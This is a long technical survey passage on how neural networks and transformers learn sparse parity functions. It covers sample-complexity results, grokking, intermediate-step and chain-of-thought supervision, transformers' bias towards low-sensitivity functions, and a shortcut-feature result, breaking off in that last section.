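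| Result | Parities | Hidden units | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, SGD | k bits, k even | depends only on k | nᵏ⁺¹ |
| Edelman and colleagues, SGD with s starting connections per unit (s > k) | k bits | (n/s)ᵏ | n²sᵏ⁻¹ |
| Kou and colleagues, sign SGD | k bits | depends only on k | nᵏ⁻¹ |
| Glasgow, standard SGD | 2 bits | a power of log n | n |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and factors that depend only on k or on the desired accuracy. These can be large. According to Kou and colleagues, Glasgow's theorem requires n to grow exponentially with a power of 1/ε to reach an error of ε.

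Glasgow calls the result near-optimal only among rotationally invariant learners, which behave the same way when all the inputs are rotated together. Such a learner can't use the fact that the target depends on two of the original bits rather than on some mixture of all of them. Exhaustive search uses this fact and needs far fewer examples.

### Delayed generalization on small training sets

A network that trains on a small fixed set of examples can fit their labels without finding S. Sometimes it finds S long after it has labelled every training example correctly, which researchers call grokking. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports grokking on sparse parity in networks trained with weight decay on far fewer than nᵏ examples.

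*A Tale of Two Circuits* examines what changes inside the network during training. A network with 1,000 hidden units was trained on 1,000 examples of a parity of three bits out of 40. Only 9,880 sets of three bits are possible, so the training examples were far more than enough to identify S. The network first fitted the training set while its accuracy on new inputs stayed near chance. Later, that accuracy jumped to 100%.

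To see which units mattered, the researchers removed as many as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large share of the network. Afterwards, six units were enough to produce the same predictions in three of the five runs, and eight were enough in the other two. The weights of these few units were about average in size until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly while the other units' weights slowly shrank.

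The researchers describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training examples and a sparse one that computes the parity. Weight decay probably decides the outcome. Once the training loss is almost zero, the main way left to reduce the total loss is to shrink the weights, and a few large units can fit the examples with less total weight than hundreds of small ones. Results were similar with weaker weight decay and with a four-bit parity. But the evidence is mostly about timing, and the researchers say only that the growth of the few units is "likely" to cause the jump.

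A later study, *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the useful changes begin well before the jump. It divided networks into a representation (everything up to the last hidden layer) and a readout (the final layer of weights). It tested them on the same kind of parity task, with three bits out of 40, and on modular addition and the composition of permutations.

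One of their measures is the smallest number of random directions that must be kept from the representation for a linear rule to separate the labels at least half the time. A smaller number means the representation separates the labels more robustly. They found that the representation improved slowly and continuously before accuracy on new inputs rose. The readout adapted faster and fitted the training examples before the representation was good enough to generalize.

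This disagrees with an earlier account by Kumar and colleagues, in which a network first keeps its features nearly fixed and only later changes them. This is compatible, however, with the late growth of a few units in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, because a unit's weights can turn towards the relevant bits before they grow. Chou and colleagues also found that delayed generalization can have other causes. In a known example with handwritten digits, an unusual training setup first made the representation worse, and the delay was the time the representation took to recover.

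Extra width could slow generalization if the readout fits the training set too early. Singh and colleagues found signs of this in small experiments on parities of three bits out of ten. As effective width grew, networks fitted the training set in fewer steps. The time they needed to label new inputs correctly also fell at first, but rose again beyond a certain width. One possible reason is that once the readout fits every training example, little error remains to drive changes in the hidden layer. The delay was smaller in runs with stronger weight decay.

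## Intermediate steps and changes of data that make parity learnable (from 2022)

The lower bounds for parity assume that the inputs are uniformly random, the examples are independent, and the learner sees only the final label. Changing any one of these assumptions can let gradient training learn parities it otherwise could not. Most work on such changes dates from 2022 onwards, but two earlier papers showed the main possibilities.

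### Separate labels for separate parts

In a second experiment from 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used pictures instead of bits. Each input was a row of k 28-by-28-pixel images, each showing one straight line. An image had the value +1 if its line sloped upwards and −1 if it sloped downwards, and the target was the product of the k values. One network gave each image a score, and a second network combined the scores into an answer.

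When trained end to end, on the final label only, the system learned the task for one or two images but made no progress on three in 20,000 steps. The researchers then added a second loss that compared each image's score with that image's own value. With this loss added, 2,500 steps were enough for every number of images they tried, up to four.

The end-to-end failure is surprising because judging a slope is easy, and so is computing a parity on three known bits. But the final label depends on the first image only through the product of its value with the values of the others. Suppose an untrained network's scores have a correlation of 0.1 with the correct values. Its best estimate of the product of the other values then has a correlation with the true product of 0.1 when there are two images, 0.01 when there are three and 0.001 when there are four. The training signal for the first image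 shrinks roughly in proportion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved for a simplified version of the task that the signal falls exponentially with the number of images, and much faster than for parities on bits if each image has many pixels. If each image has its own label, its training signal no longer depends on the product of the other values.

### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, changed the inputs instead of the labels. Half of their inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits (those in S) are either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random. Because the number of relevant bits, k, is odd, the label in this second half equals their shared value. Over all inputs, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, and the irrelevant bits have none.

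After one gradient step, some hidden units have nearly equal weights on the bits in S and almost no weight elsewhere. The output layer can then build the parity from these units. Daniely and Malach proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the parity in this way if k is at most about the tenth root of n, which is only about 4 when n is a million. They also proved that linear methods with fixed features fail on the same data unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with k.

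Their inputs reveal S even without labels, because two relevant bits agree on three quarters of all inputs and any other pair agrees on half. A less artificial change is to bias every bit in the same way, without using S, so that the bits are independent and each has an average of μ.

1. If bit i is relevant, yxᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits, so its average is μᵏ⁻¹.
2. If bit i is irrelevant, yxᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits, so its average is μᵏ⁺¹.

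For uniform bits, μ and both averages are 0. If 90% of the bits are +1, then μ = 0.8, and for k = 5 the averages are 0.41 and 0.26. For k = 20 the same bias gives only 0.014 and 0.009, but if 97.6% of the bits are +1, the averages are 0.39 and 0.36, and a learner with ten thousand examples can easily tell the relevant bits from the others. Cornacchia and Massoulié note that several papers have shown that shifting the average of the inputs breaks symmetries and makes learning easier.

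A network trained only on biased inputs may still do badly on uniform ones. At the strongest bias above, a typical input has at most one of the 20 relevant bits on, whereas a uniform input has about ten. This suggests a curriculum that starts with biased inputs and later switches to uniform ones. The network finds the relevant bits in the first stage, and in the second it only has to fit a function of how many are on. Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel analysed curricula for parities in 2023.

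### Inputs from a random walk

In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) used inputs that are each uniformly random but not independent of one another. The first input is random, and each later one either repeats the previous input or flips one randomly chosen bit of it. If a flip changes the label of a parity, the flipped bit is in S; otherwise it is not. With five relevant bits out of 50, it takes about 114 flips on average for every relevant bit to flip at least once.

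A program could record which flips change the label. Gradient descent can extract the same information if the loss compares the change in the network's output with the change in the label from one example to the next. If all the hidden weights start at zero, as in the paper's theorem, the first gradient for the weight on bit j is proportional to the sum of Δy·Δxⱼ over the batch, where Δ means the change since the previous example.

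If bit j is irrelevant, every term in this sum is zero, because y never changes at the same time as xⱼ. If bit j is relevant, each flip contributes +4 or −4, depending on the other relevant bits. These contributions average to zero in the long run, so the gradient still has no steady direction, but after m flips their sum is typically about 4√m in size. These random fluctuations affect only the weights on the relevant bits, whereas with independent examples they affect all the weights alike and hide S.

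The theorem covers every function of k bits in which each relevant bit has enough influence on the output. One large batch trains the hidden layer, and then ordinary SGD trains the output layer. For fixed k and fixed accuracy, the number of examples is proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors, instead of to a power of n whose exponent grows with k. The constants are far from practical. If the allowed chance of failure is proportional to ε, the bound on the number of examples grows as 1/ε¹⁸.

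In the experiments, Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on a parity of five bits out of 50, one example at a time. The network reached high accuracy with inputs from a random walk and the new loss, but learned nothing significant from the same number of independent inputs, whichever loss they used. They also tried a function of seven bits whose smallest term contains five. Its terms appeared in the network's output at about the same time, whereas with independent examples terms typically appear step by step.

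The loss matters less than the theorem implies. Networks trained with the ordinary squared loss also learned the five-bit parity from random-walk inputs, in some cases faster than with the new loss. Cornacchia and colleagues do not have a theory for this, but they proved that a random walk helps little with the ordinary losses if the batches are large, because an average over a long stretch of the walk is close to an average over independent inputs.

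### Parity as a series of two-bit steps

Intermediate supervision leaves the inputs uniform and independent but adds labels for partial results. Any parity can be computed as a series of two-bit parities, or XORs. Take S = {1, 3, 4, 6} and the input 110101, with bits coded as 0 and 1 and all sums taken modulo 2.

| Arrangement | Steps | Values for 110101 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | x₁, then add x₃, then add x₄, then add x₆ | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
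| Tree | x₁ + x₃, then x₄ + x₆, then the sum of these two | 1, 0, 1 |

The last value is the parity. During training, which uses teacher forcing, the model receives the input and the correct values of all earlier steps, and predicts the next one. Each prediction then depends on only two of the values the model receives.

In the tree, the model has to find the right pair for each step. A parity on 32 of 64 bits takes 31 steps, with fewer than 100,000 candidate pairs in total, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidate sets of bits without the steps. The chain is easier still. When the previous value is 0, the next value equals the new bit, so on those examples a single input bit correlates perfectly with the label. The steps serve the same purpose as the small terms of a staircase, but someone has to supply them.

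*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved this for the tree arrangement. It studied a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, and parities of half of the n input bits. When trained with labels for the intermediate steps, the network learns the parity by SGD in a polynomial number of examples and updates. The 2017 theorem on gradients implies that without these labels, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates for almost all choices of S.

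When the trained model is in use, nobody gives it the correct earlier steps, so it has to rely on its own. This lowers accuracy only slightly if each step is reliable. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong, so with 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

The theorem applies to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, not just parity. Each such function has a circuit of polynomial size, and the output of each gate can serve as a step. Wies and colleagues proved that their network learns the function if the training data include all these outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from final labels alone. Parity is easier, since Gaussian elimination can learn it efficiently from those labels.

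They also trained a Transformer the size of the language model BERT-base on parities of half the input bits. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the intermediate steps, but without them it failed even after more than two million updates. In the runs that succeeded, accuracy stayed near chance for a while, then passed 60% and soon exceeded 95%.

Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few intermediate labels would help as much as a complete set. For parity, counting suggests that they would not. If S contains 20 of 100 bits and the only extra label is the parity of ten of those 20, the learner still has to find the ten bits among 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten.

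### Transformers that write out their steps

A Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes a sequence of tokens, which here are single bits. At each position it takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and training adjusts these weights, called attention. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes out before its answer.

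Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) analysed a one-layer Transformer that computes a tree of two-bit parities. At each step, attention averages the earlier values, coded as ±1, and the model applies a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the attention falls equally on two values a and b, the result is φ((a + b)/2) = ab, their parity. Training therefore only has to find which two positions to attend to at each step.

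At the start, attention is spread evenly over all earlier positions. The gradient then contains averages, over the training examples, of the product of a step's correct value and two earlier values. For the right pair of earlier values, this product is 1 on every example. For most other pairs, it averages roughly zero, with an error of about 0.003 for 100,000 examples. With teacher forcing and slightly more than n² examples, a single gradient step can learn any parity on k bits, where k is a power of 2. The network already has two-bit parity built in through the function φ.

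Kim and Suzuki extended the lower bound for training without intermediate steps to finite training sets. This bound is weaker than the one for the population gradient, because two parities can be slightly correlated on a finite sample. With n¹⁵ examples, it guarantees only that training takes more than about n updates, compared with one update for the network that has the steps. The bound becomes exponential only when the number of examples is exponential.

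Teacher forcing matters. Kim and Suzuki trained four versions of their model on 100,000 examples of 64 bits, with 32 of the bits in S.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final label only | no progress, with attention spread almost evenly |
| Labels for all steps, each computed from the model's own earlier steps | loss on the steps fell, but the final answer stayed at chance |
| Labels for all steps, with teacher forcing | solved |
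| Labels for all steps, own earlier steps, with a consistency check | solved, one level of the tree after another |

In the second version, errors in the early steps corrupt the inputs to the later ones. The consistency check runs the model on extra random inputs without labels. If one level of the tree still gives nearly the same output for all of these inputs, the check blocks the levels that depend on it, so training can finish one level before starting the next. In theory, learning a parity of k bits this way takes log₂ k updates, or five for 32 bits.

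Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, used the chain arrangement, which adds one bit at a time. They proved that a one-layer Transformer can represent the parity without intermediate steps but needs exponentially many examples in k to learn it that way. With the steps, n examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The exponential lower bound comes from the memory bounds described earlier, so it covers only networks whose weights hold too little information to store the equations. It also requires k to be at most about n/log⁴ n, which is less than 1 when n is 5,000.

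Wen and colleagues saw this contrast in experiments that trained small GPT-2-type networks on up to ten million fresh examples. For n = 100, a one-layer network without the intermediate steps failed to learn within that limit once k reached 4. With the steps, it learned every parity they tried, from k = 20 to k = 100, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k. In a trained network, attention at each step was mainly on the next bit of S.

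Repeated training on a small set of examples also helped. For six bits out of 20, most networks learned the parity without intermediate steps from 10,000 examples after up to 1,000 passes, although networks given the steps needed only five passes. One network learned from 50,000 examples but failed with a million. During the successful run, its attention gradually concentrated on fewer positions while the loss was still flat, but this does not explain why the larger training set was worse. The reason may be that chance correlations in a small sample provide a useful gradient, and these correlations fade as the sample grows.

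To see whether ordinary reasoning has a similar structure, Wen and colleagues measured attention in Qwen2-7B, a pretrained language model, on school mathematics problems. Attention was more concentrated when the problems came with worked solutions than when they were followed directly by the answer. This fits the idea that each written step depends on only a few earlier ones, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true dependencies in such text.

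### The globality barrier

For parity, it is easy to say how many bits a learner must consider together. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure for other tasks, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, carry a detectable amount of information about the label, meaning at least an inverse polynomial in n. The measure includes the counts because a Transformer can easily obtain them by averaging over all positions. The degree grows with k for a sparse parity, but the counts alone determine the answer for the full parity.

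The main example is the task of deciding whether two given points in a graph are connected. The input lists the edges of either one cycle of 2n points or two separate cycles of n points. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A Transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more in 100,000 updates, each with 512 fresh examples.

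Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard Transformer with random starting weights can efficiently do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows. They proved the negative half for one variant of the cycle task, under gradient descent on the population loss. Their result holds for a single rule, whereas most lower bounds for parity need a large family of possible targets. The difficulty comes from how the input presents the rule.

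They then asked whether a scratchpad, a space where the model writes tokens before it answers, removes the barrier. The answer depends on what the training data contain:

- If the model can write whatever it likes and training does not label what it writes, the barrier remains. The proof by Abbe and colleagues extends to this case.
- If training labels the steps, what matters is the largest number of tokens that any one step depends on. For parity this number is two, so the barrier disappears.
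- If each step also applies the same rule to the result of the step before, the model can often continue for longer than it did in training. Abbe and colleagues call this an inductive scratchpad. With it, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits also worked on 50 to 55 bits.

The third case addresses a weakness of the second. A model trained on labelled steps may do well at its training lengths but still fail on longer inputs, because it has learned which parts of the input to use at each position instead of a rule it can repeat.

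### When nobody supplies the steps

Most text contains many answers but few complete derivations. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) models this with the full parity. A fraction p of the training examples contain a worked solution with every partial product, and the rest give only the answer. The model first trains on next-token prediction, predicting each token from the ones before it. It then trains by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for generating good answers. In one simple method, STaR, the model generates answers and then trains again on those that earn the reward.

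After the first stage, the model reproduces the training mixture. It answers without a worked solution with probability 1 − p, and about half of these answers are correct, since it has not learned to compute the parity in one step. The paper proves that the first round of STaR amounts to next-token prediction on a new mixture with a different share of worked solutions.

A short calculation shows why the share rises. If the model carries out its worked solutions correctly, all of them survive the selection, but only half of the bare answers do. The share of worked solutions therefore becomes

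p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p),

which doubles the ratio of worked solutions to bare answers. If the model matches the new mixture each time, a starting share of 1% grows as follows.

| Rounds | Worked solutions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% |
| 6 | 39% | 70% |
| 9 | 84% | 92% |

The improvement can look sudden if the model always outputs its most probable next token. The first token of a worked solution is x₁, and half of the bare answers are the same token. After writing it, the model continues only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, that is, if p exceeds one third. Until then, it stops after one token and is right half the time. In the example, p passes one third in the sixth round, and the model then writes out the full solution every time.

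Here the model learns the steps for computing parity during next-token prediction, from the rare worked solutions, and reinforcement learning only makes it use them more often. If the data contain no worked solutions, p is zero and stays zero however many rounds follow. The model could still write other tokens before its answer, but it would have to discover useful steps by chance.

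## Transformers and their preference for functions that change slowly (from 2023)

Most of the difficulties described so far affect any network trained by gradient descent. Transformers have a further difficulty with parity that comes from attention and would remain even if every gradient were exact.

An attention head scores every position in the input, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values at those positions. With 1,000 positions and scores between −1 and 1, no position can have a weight above 0.75%, so flipping one bit barely changes the average. If all the scores are equal, the head outputs the share of bits that are on. This share is 0.500 when 500 bits are on and 0.501 when 501 are on, although the two inputs have opposite parities.

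This averaging over positions happens inside the network whenever it processes an input, and it limits which functions the network can easily compute. It is a separate obstacle from the averaging over examples, which happens only in training and hides S from the gradient.

Either obstacle can occur without the other. A fully connected network has no attention, but its gradient still contains almost no information about which ten of 100 bits a parity depends on. The full parity of 1,000 bits has only one candidate for S, but a transformer's output must change whenever any one bit does. An LSTM can avoid that problem by keeping a running parity as it reads. Hahn and Rofin (2024) note in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that recurrent networks easily learn parity and still compute it correctly on inputs longer than those in training, whereas transformers struggle with both.

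### What transformers can compute in principle

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved the first limits of this kind. Its strongest result assumes hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. The result also assumes that the number of layers and heads stays fixed as inputs get longer, but it allows any weights and activation functions.

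The proof fixes some input bits so that the heads attend to them. For example, if a head gives its highest score to a 1 at position 5, setting that bit to 1 makes the head attend only to that position. Hahn showed that one can fix 10% of the bits, or any other share, so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n. On long inputs, some of the remaining bits then have no effect on the output, but flipping any of them changes the parity. The argument does not apply to a rule such as "every bit is 1", because a single 0 makes the rule false and one head can detect it.

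Real transformers use soft attention, the weighted average described above. Hahn proved a weaker limit for these, assuming smooth activation functions. Without layer normalization, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by the input length n. The transformer may still give the right answer, but its confidence falls towards 50% as the input grows.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a transformer by hand that computes parity with perfect accuracy. One way to do this is to count the bits that are on. A first layer averages the bits, which gives m/n, where m is that count and n is the number of bits. The transformer then marks the position i where i = m. Two more heads, one averaging over the odd positions and one over the even ones, show whether m is odd or even. If m is 0, no position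 matches. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer construction that handles this case separately by computing 1/(2n) − m/n, which is positive only if m = 0.

In such constructions the right answer may differ from the wrong one by only about 1/n. Chiang and Cholak restored the lost confidence with layer normalization, a standard component that subtracts the mean from the numbers at a position and divides by their standard deviation. If the numbers are nearly equal, the division greatly magnifies their differences. Software normally adds a small constant ε to the variance to prevent division by zero. When ε is 0.00001, a common setting, one layer can magnify differences at most 316 times, so unlimited magnification requires ε to approach zero. Chiang and Cholak reported that SGD did not find such a solution in practice.

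### Sharp and isolated solutions

Hahn's limit for soft attention seems to rule out too much, because it applies equally to the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn easily. A transformer can compute this function by giving the first position a much higher attention score than the others. With n = 1,000, a position whose score is about 14 above all the others receives 99.9% of the weight, and the required gap grows only with the logarithm of n. The same method works for any function of a few bits.

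Hahn and Rofin wanted a theory that separates these easy functions from parity, and based it on sensitivity. They proved that

C × (average squared magnification) ≥ sensitivity/√(n log n) − H/n,

where H is the number of heads in each layer, C depends on the size of the weights, and the magnification is the combined effect of layer normalization in all the layers. The first bit has a sensitivity of 1 and majority a sensitivity of about √n, so neither needs more magnification as n grows. The full parity has sensitivity n. Between 100 and 10,000 bits, the right-hand side for parity rises about sevenfold, so either the weights or the magnification must grow.

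High magnification makes a network fragile because it requires the numbers entering a normalization step to be almost equal, and a small change to the weights usually increases the differences between them. Hahn and Rofin measured this fragility by moving all the weights a small distance in a random direction and averaging the squared change in the output. For a transformer that computes a Boolean function, this average is at least the function's sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. This bound holds for arbitrarily small changes to the weights if the inputs are long enough.

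For parity, the bound is close to 1. A network that always outputs 0 also has a mean squared error of 1 on parity, so even a tiny random change makes the transformer about as inaccurate as one that ignores its input. For majority, the first bit and k-sparse parity, the bound approaches zero as n grows.

Consistent with this, when Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on increasingly long inputs, the loss around the solutions became steeper for parity but hardly changed for majority. The theorem does not apply if the transformer writes out intermediate steps, which fits the success of chain of thought on parity.

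This makes failure plausible, since gradient descent would have to find a very small region of parameter space and stay there. It does not prove that training must fail, because the theorem describes the surroundings of a solution, not the path to it, and does not specify how long the inputs must be.

### Random transformers

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how much of weight space such solutions occupy. They count an answer only if the output is at least a fixed distance from zero, and they keep the weights within fixed limits. Under these conditions, if ε is above zero, no transformer can compute a non-constant function on arbitrarily long inputs.

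With ε = 0, they proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs on which no single bit flip changes the answer, once n is large enough. For D numbers per position and L layers, there are at least n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs. Parity has none, so a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute it on long inputs. This is a bias of transformers rather than a property of most Boolean functions, since a completely random function has about a 37% chance of having no such input.

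The theorem also covers k-sparse parity, because flipping any one of k bits changes the answer for every input. For the same reason, it covers the function that returns only the first bit. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits.

| Target | Sensitivity | Inputs that no single flip affects | Ruled out for long inputs | Learned at 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity | n | none | yes | no |
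| First bit | 1 | none | yes | yes |
| Majority | about √n | exponentially many | no | yes |

The second row shows that the theorem predicts little at practical lengths. For D = 512 and six layers, it gives more than n³⁷ unaffected inputs. At n = 100 that would be over 10⁷⁴, but only about 10³⁰ inputs exist, so the theorem cannot apply until n is above 300. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that the result is asymptotic and that training is not the same as drawing weights at random. That difference matters especially for parity, as the comparison with Bayesian sampling showed.

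The experiments with random weights are more direct evidence. Kövér and colleagues generated 500 transformers with each of four common methods for choosing starting weights. On 100-bit inputs, most strings had a sensitivity at or near zero, which is a stronger bias than the theorem requires.

### Transformers, LSTMs and noisy inputs

In 2023 Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues compared trained transformers with LSTMs on sparse Boolean functions. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes their findings. Transformers preferred functions of lower sensitivity and were robust to wrong labels, while LSTMs generally failed on sparse parities with more than 20 input bits, even without noise. An LSTM can easily keep a running parity of all the bits, but a sparse parity has low sensitivity and requires the learner to work out which bits to ignore.

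Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues reported in 2025 that the low sensitivity of transformers also makes them robust to errors in their inputs at test time. If each input bit flips with probability p, the chance that a function's output changes is at most p times its sensitivity. When p is 5%, the bound is 5% for a function of sensitivity 1 and 20% for a function of sensitivity 4.

Peters and colleagues put the errors in the training data instead. They computed each label from a clean random string, then flipped each bit of the string with probability p before giving it to the model. They tested whether the model would learn the true rule and apply it correctly to clean strings. In each setting, they trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs, each with random starting weights and training settings.

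The median transformer did better than the best of the 300 LSTMs at learning majorities of 5 bits out of 20, 5 out of 40 and 3 out of 50 from 2,000 examples with modest noise. For parity on 4 of 20 bits, a run counted as successful if it reached 95% accuracy on clean inputs. Many runs of both kinds failed. The two architectures succeeded about equally often without noise, but only transformers learned the parity from noisy inputs.

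For a parity, flipping input bits has the same effect as making some labels wrong. The label matches the parity of the noisy string when an even number of the relevant bits flipped. With p = 0.1 and k = 4, the chance of this is about 70%, by the same formula as for sums of noisy labels. So the task is learning parity with noise, and the best predictor is still the true parity function, applied to the noisy string. Likewise, the best predictor for the majority of an odd number of bits is the majority of their noisy values.

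Most functions are not. One example is the AND of two bits with 30% noise. If both noisy bits are on, the chance that both clean bits were on is 0.7², or 49%, so the best guess is "no" even then. On noisy data, always answering "no" is right 75% of the time, while computing AND from the noisy bits is right 74.5% of the time. On clean inputs, AND is always right, and always answering "no" is still right only 75% of the time.

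In Fourier terms, noise multiplies the coefficient on a set of s bits by (1 − 2p)ˢ. At p = 0.1, a single-bit term keeps 80% of its size and a five-bit term only 33%. The best predictor is the sign of what remains, so it depends more on the small terms. A parity has only one term, and shrinking it does not change its sign. For random functions of many bits, Peters and colleagues calculated that the best predictor's average sensitivity is about

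(n/π) arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)).

At p = 0.3 this is about 0.24n, half the sensitivity of the original function.

They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. The best predictor on noisy inputs was never more sensitive than the true function. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data, with little overfitting, but usually failed on clean inputs. The transformers succeeded on clean inputs only when the best predictor for noisy inputs was nearly the same as the true function.

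Most of these failures can be explained without a preference for low sensitivity, because any learner that minimises the loss well will choose a simpler function if it has a lower loss on the noisy data. To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues built a function whose best predictor on noisy data was much less sensitive than the function itself but hardly more accurate. Transformers still settled on the simpler function, while LSTMs memorised the training examples. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity let transformers learn the true function, but only if the term had the right weight. This is good evidence of a bias towards low sensitivity, though it comes from one specially designed function. Peters and colleagues also note that natural data may not contain enough noise for the effect to matter.

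### Transformers and fully connected networks

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the ordinary fully connected networks of earlier sections. The main targets were parities on half of the input bits, which are much more sensitive than parity on 4 of 20 bits. Paren trained both models for up to 10,000 steps with batches of 256 and averaged at least five runs for each setting.

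With 8,000 training examples, both reliably learned parities with 16 input bits. With ten times as many examples, the limit for the MLP rose to 22 bits, but the transformer did worse. With fresh examples at every step, the transformer failed on parities with more than ten bits. The table gives the transformer's accuracy in percent for 18 input bits. In the last two columns, Paren increased the number of steps with the size of the training set, so that each example came up about 320 times.

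| Training examples | Uses of each example in 10,000 steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy, 320 uses | Test accuracy, 320 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 320 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 107 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 32 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Fresh at every step | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | – | – |

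With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000, it could not even fit the training set in 10,000 steps, but it learned the parity perfectly in 100,000 steps. More data slowed training without lowering the accuracy the transformer could eventually reach. Differences between neighbouring rows need some caution, because the two results for 8,000 examples differ by five points in test accuracy despite coming from the same number of steps.

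Paren attributes the slowdown to the greater diversity of the data and argues that it persists even when the number of steps also grows. At 22 bits, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, although the larger set was given ten times as many steps. But a smaller set is easier to memorise, and test accuracy was 59.7% with the smaller set and 70.2% with the larger one.

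Diversity also cannot explain the results for 12 bits. Only 4,096 strings of 12 bits exist, so a training set of 80,000 contains each about 20 times on average, and fresh sampling adds no new ones. Yet the transformer reached 97.5% test accuracy with the fixed set and 49.9% with fresh samples. One difference is that some strings appear more often than others in a fixed set, and these imbalances push the weights in the same direction throughout training. With fresh samples, the imbalances change at every step and tend to cancel out. This agrees with the idea that chance correlations helped learning on the small training sets of Wen and colleagues. Paren cites work by Jingwen Liu and colleagues that also attributes faster learning on small, repeated datasets to sampling biases.

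Paren took advantage of the effect with a simple curriculum, training first on a tenth of an 80,000-example training set and then on the full set. The best of the three schedules tested spent 90% of the steps on the smaller set.

When some labels were wrong, transformers lost less accuracy than MLPs, which tended to memorise the errors. But transformers lost more accuracy as the number of bits grew. This matches the preference for low sensitivity that Peters and colleagues found, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP. It also had dropout and weight decay, two standard methods against overfitting that the MLP lacked, and these may account for some of its resistance to wrong labels. Size is less likely to explain its trouble with large parities. With fresh examples, an MLP with about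 2,000 weights learned parities with up to 18 input bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled at eight. But the learning rates also differed, and Paren presents the results as a comparison of two setups, not as a test of which architecture is better.

Paren also tested inputs that contained several parities at once. In one experiment, five small parities each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth always matched it. A majority vote among the five small parities is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both models fitted the training set almost perfectly but struggled to use the sixth parity once it had ten or more input bits, or 14 if the small parities had only two bits each. With fresh examples, the MLP improved in every case, while the transformer often did worse.

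## From parity to behaviour: shortcuts, skills built on skills, and arguments about scheming (from 2023)

Paren's networks struggled to use a parity that always matched the label when the inputs also contained several parities that matched it 60% of the time. Real datasets contain many such partial clues. Most photographs of cows contain grass, for example, so a network can label them fairly well by detecting grass. Researchers call a clue a shortcut, or a spurious feature, when it matches the label in the training data but is not part of the rule people want the network to learn.

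### A shortcut before XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that SGD can learn a shortcut before even the smallest interesting parity. Each input has n bits, and the label is −x₁x₂. The shortcut is a third bit, x₃, which matches the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The remaining bits are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. Without the shortcut, this is the task that Glasgow's network learned from about n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

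The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log n. After a run long enough to learn XOR on its own, accuracy tends to 100% on inputs where x₃ matches the label and to 0% on inputs where it does not. In effect, the network returns x₃. Training has three phases:

1. A hidden unit with a positive output weight should be active when the label is +1, so its weight on x₃ should be positive too. A unit with a negative output weight needs a negative weight on x₃. About half the units start with the wrong sign, and the gradient corrects them very quickly.
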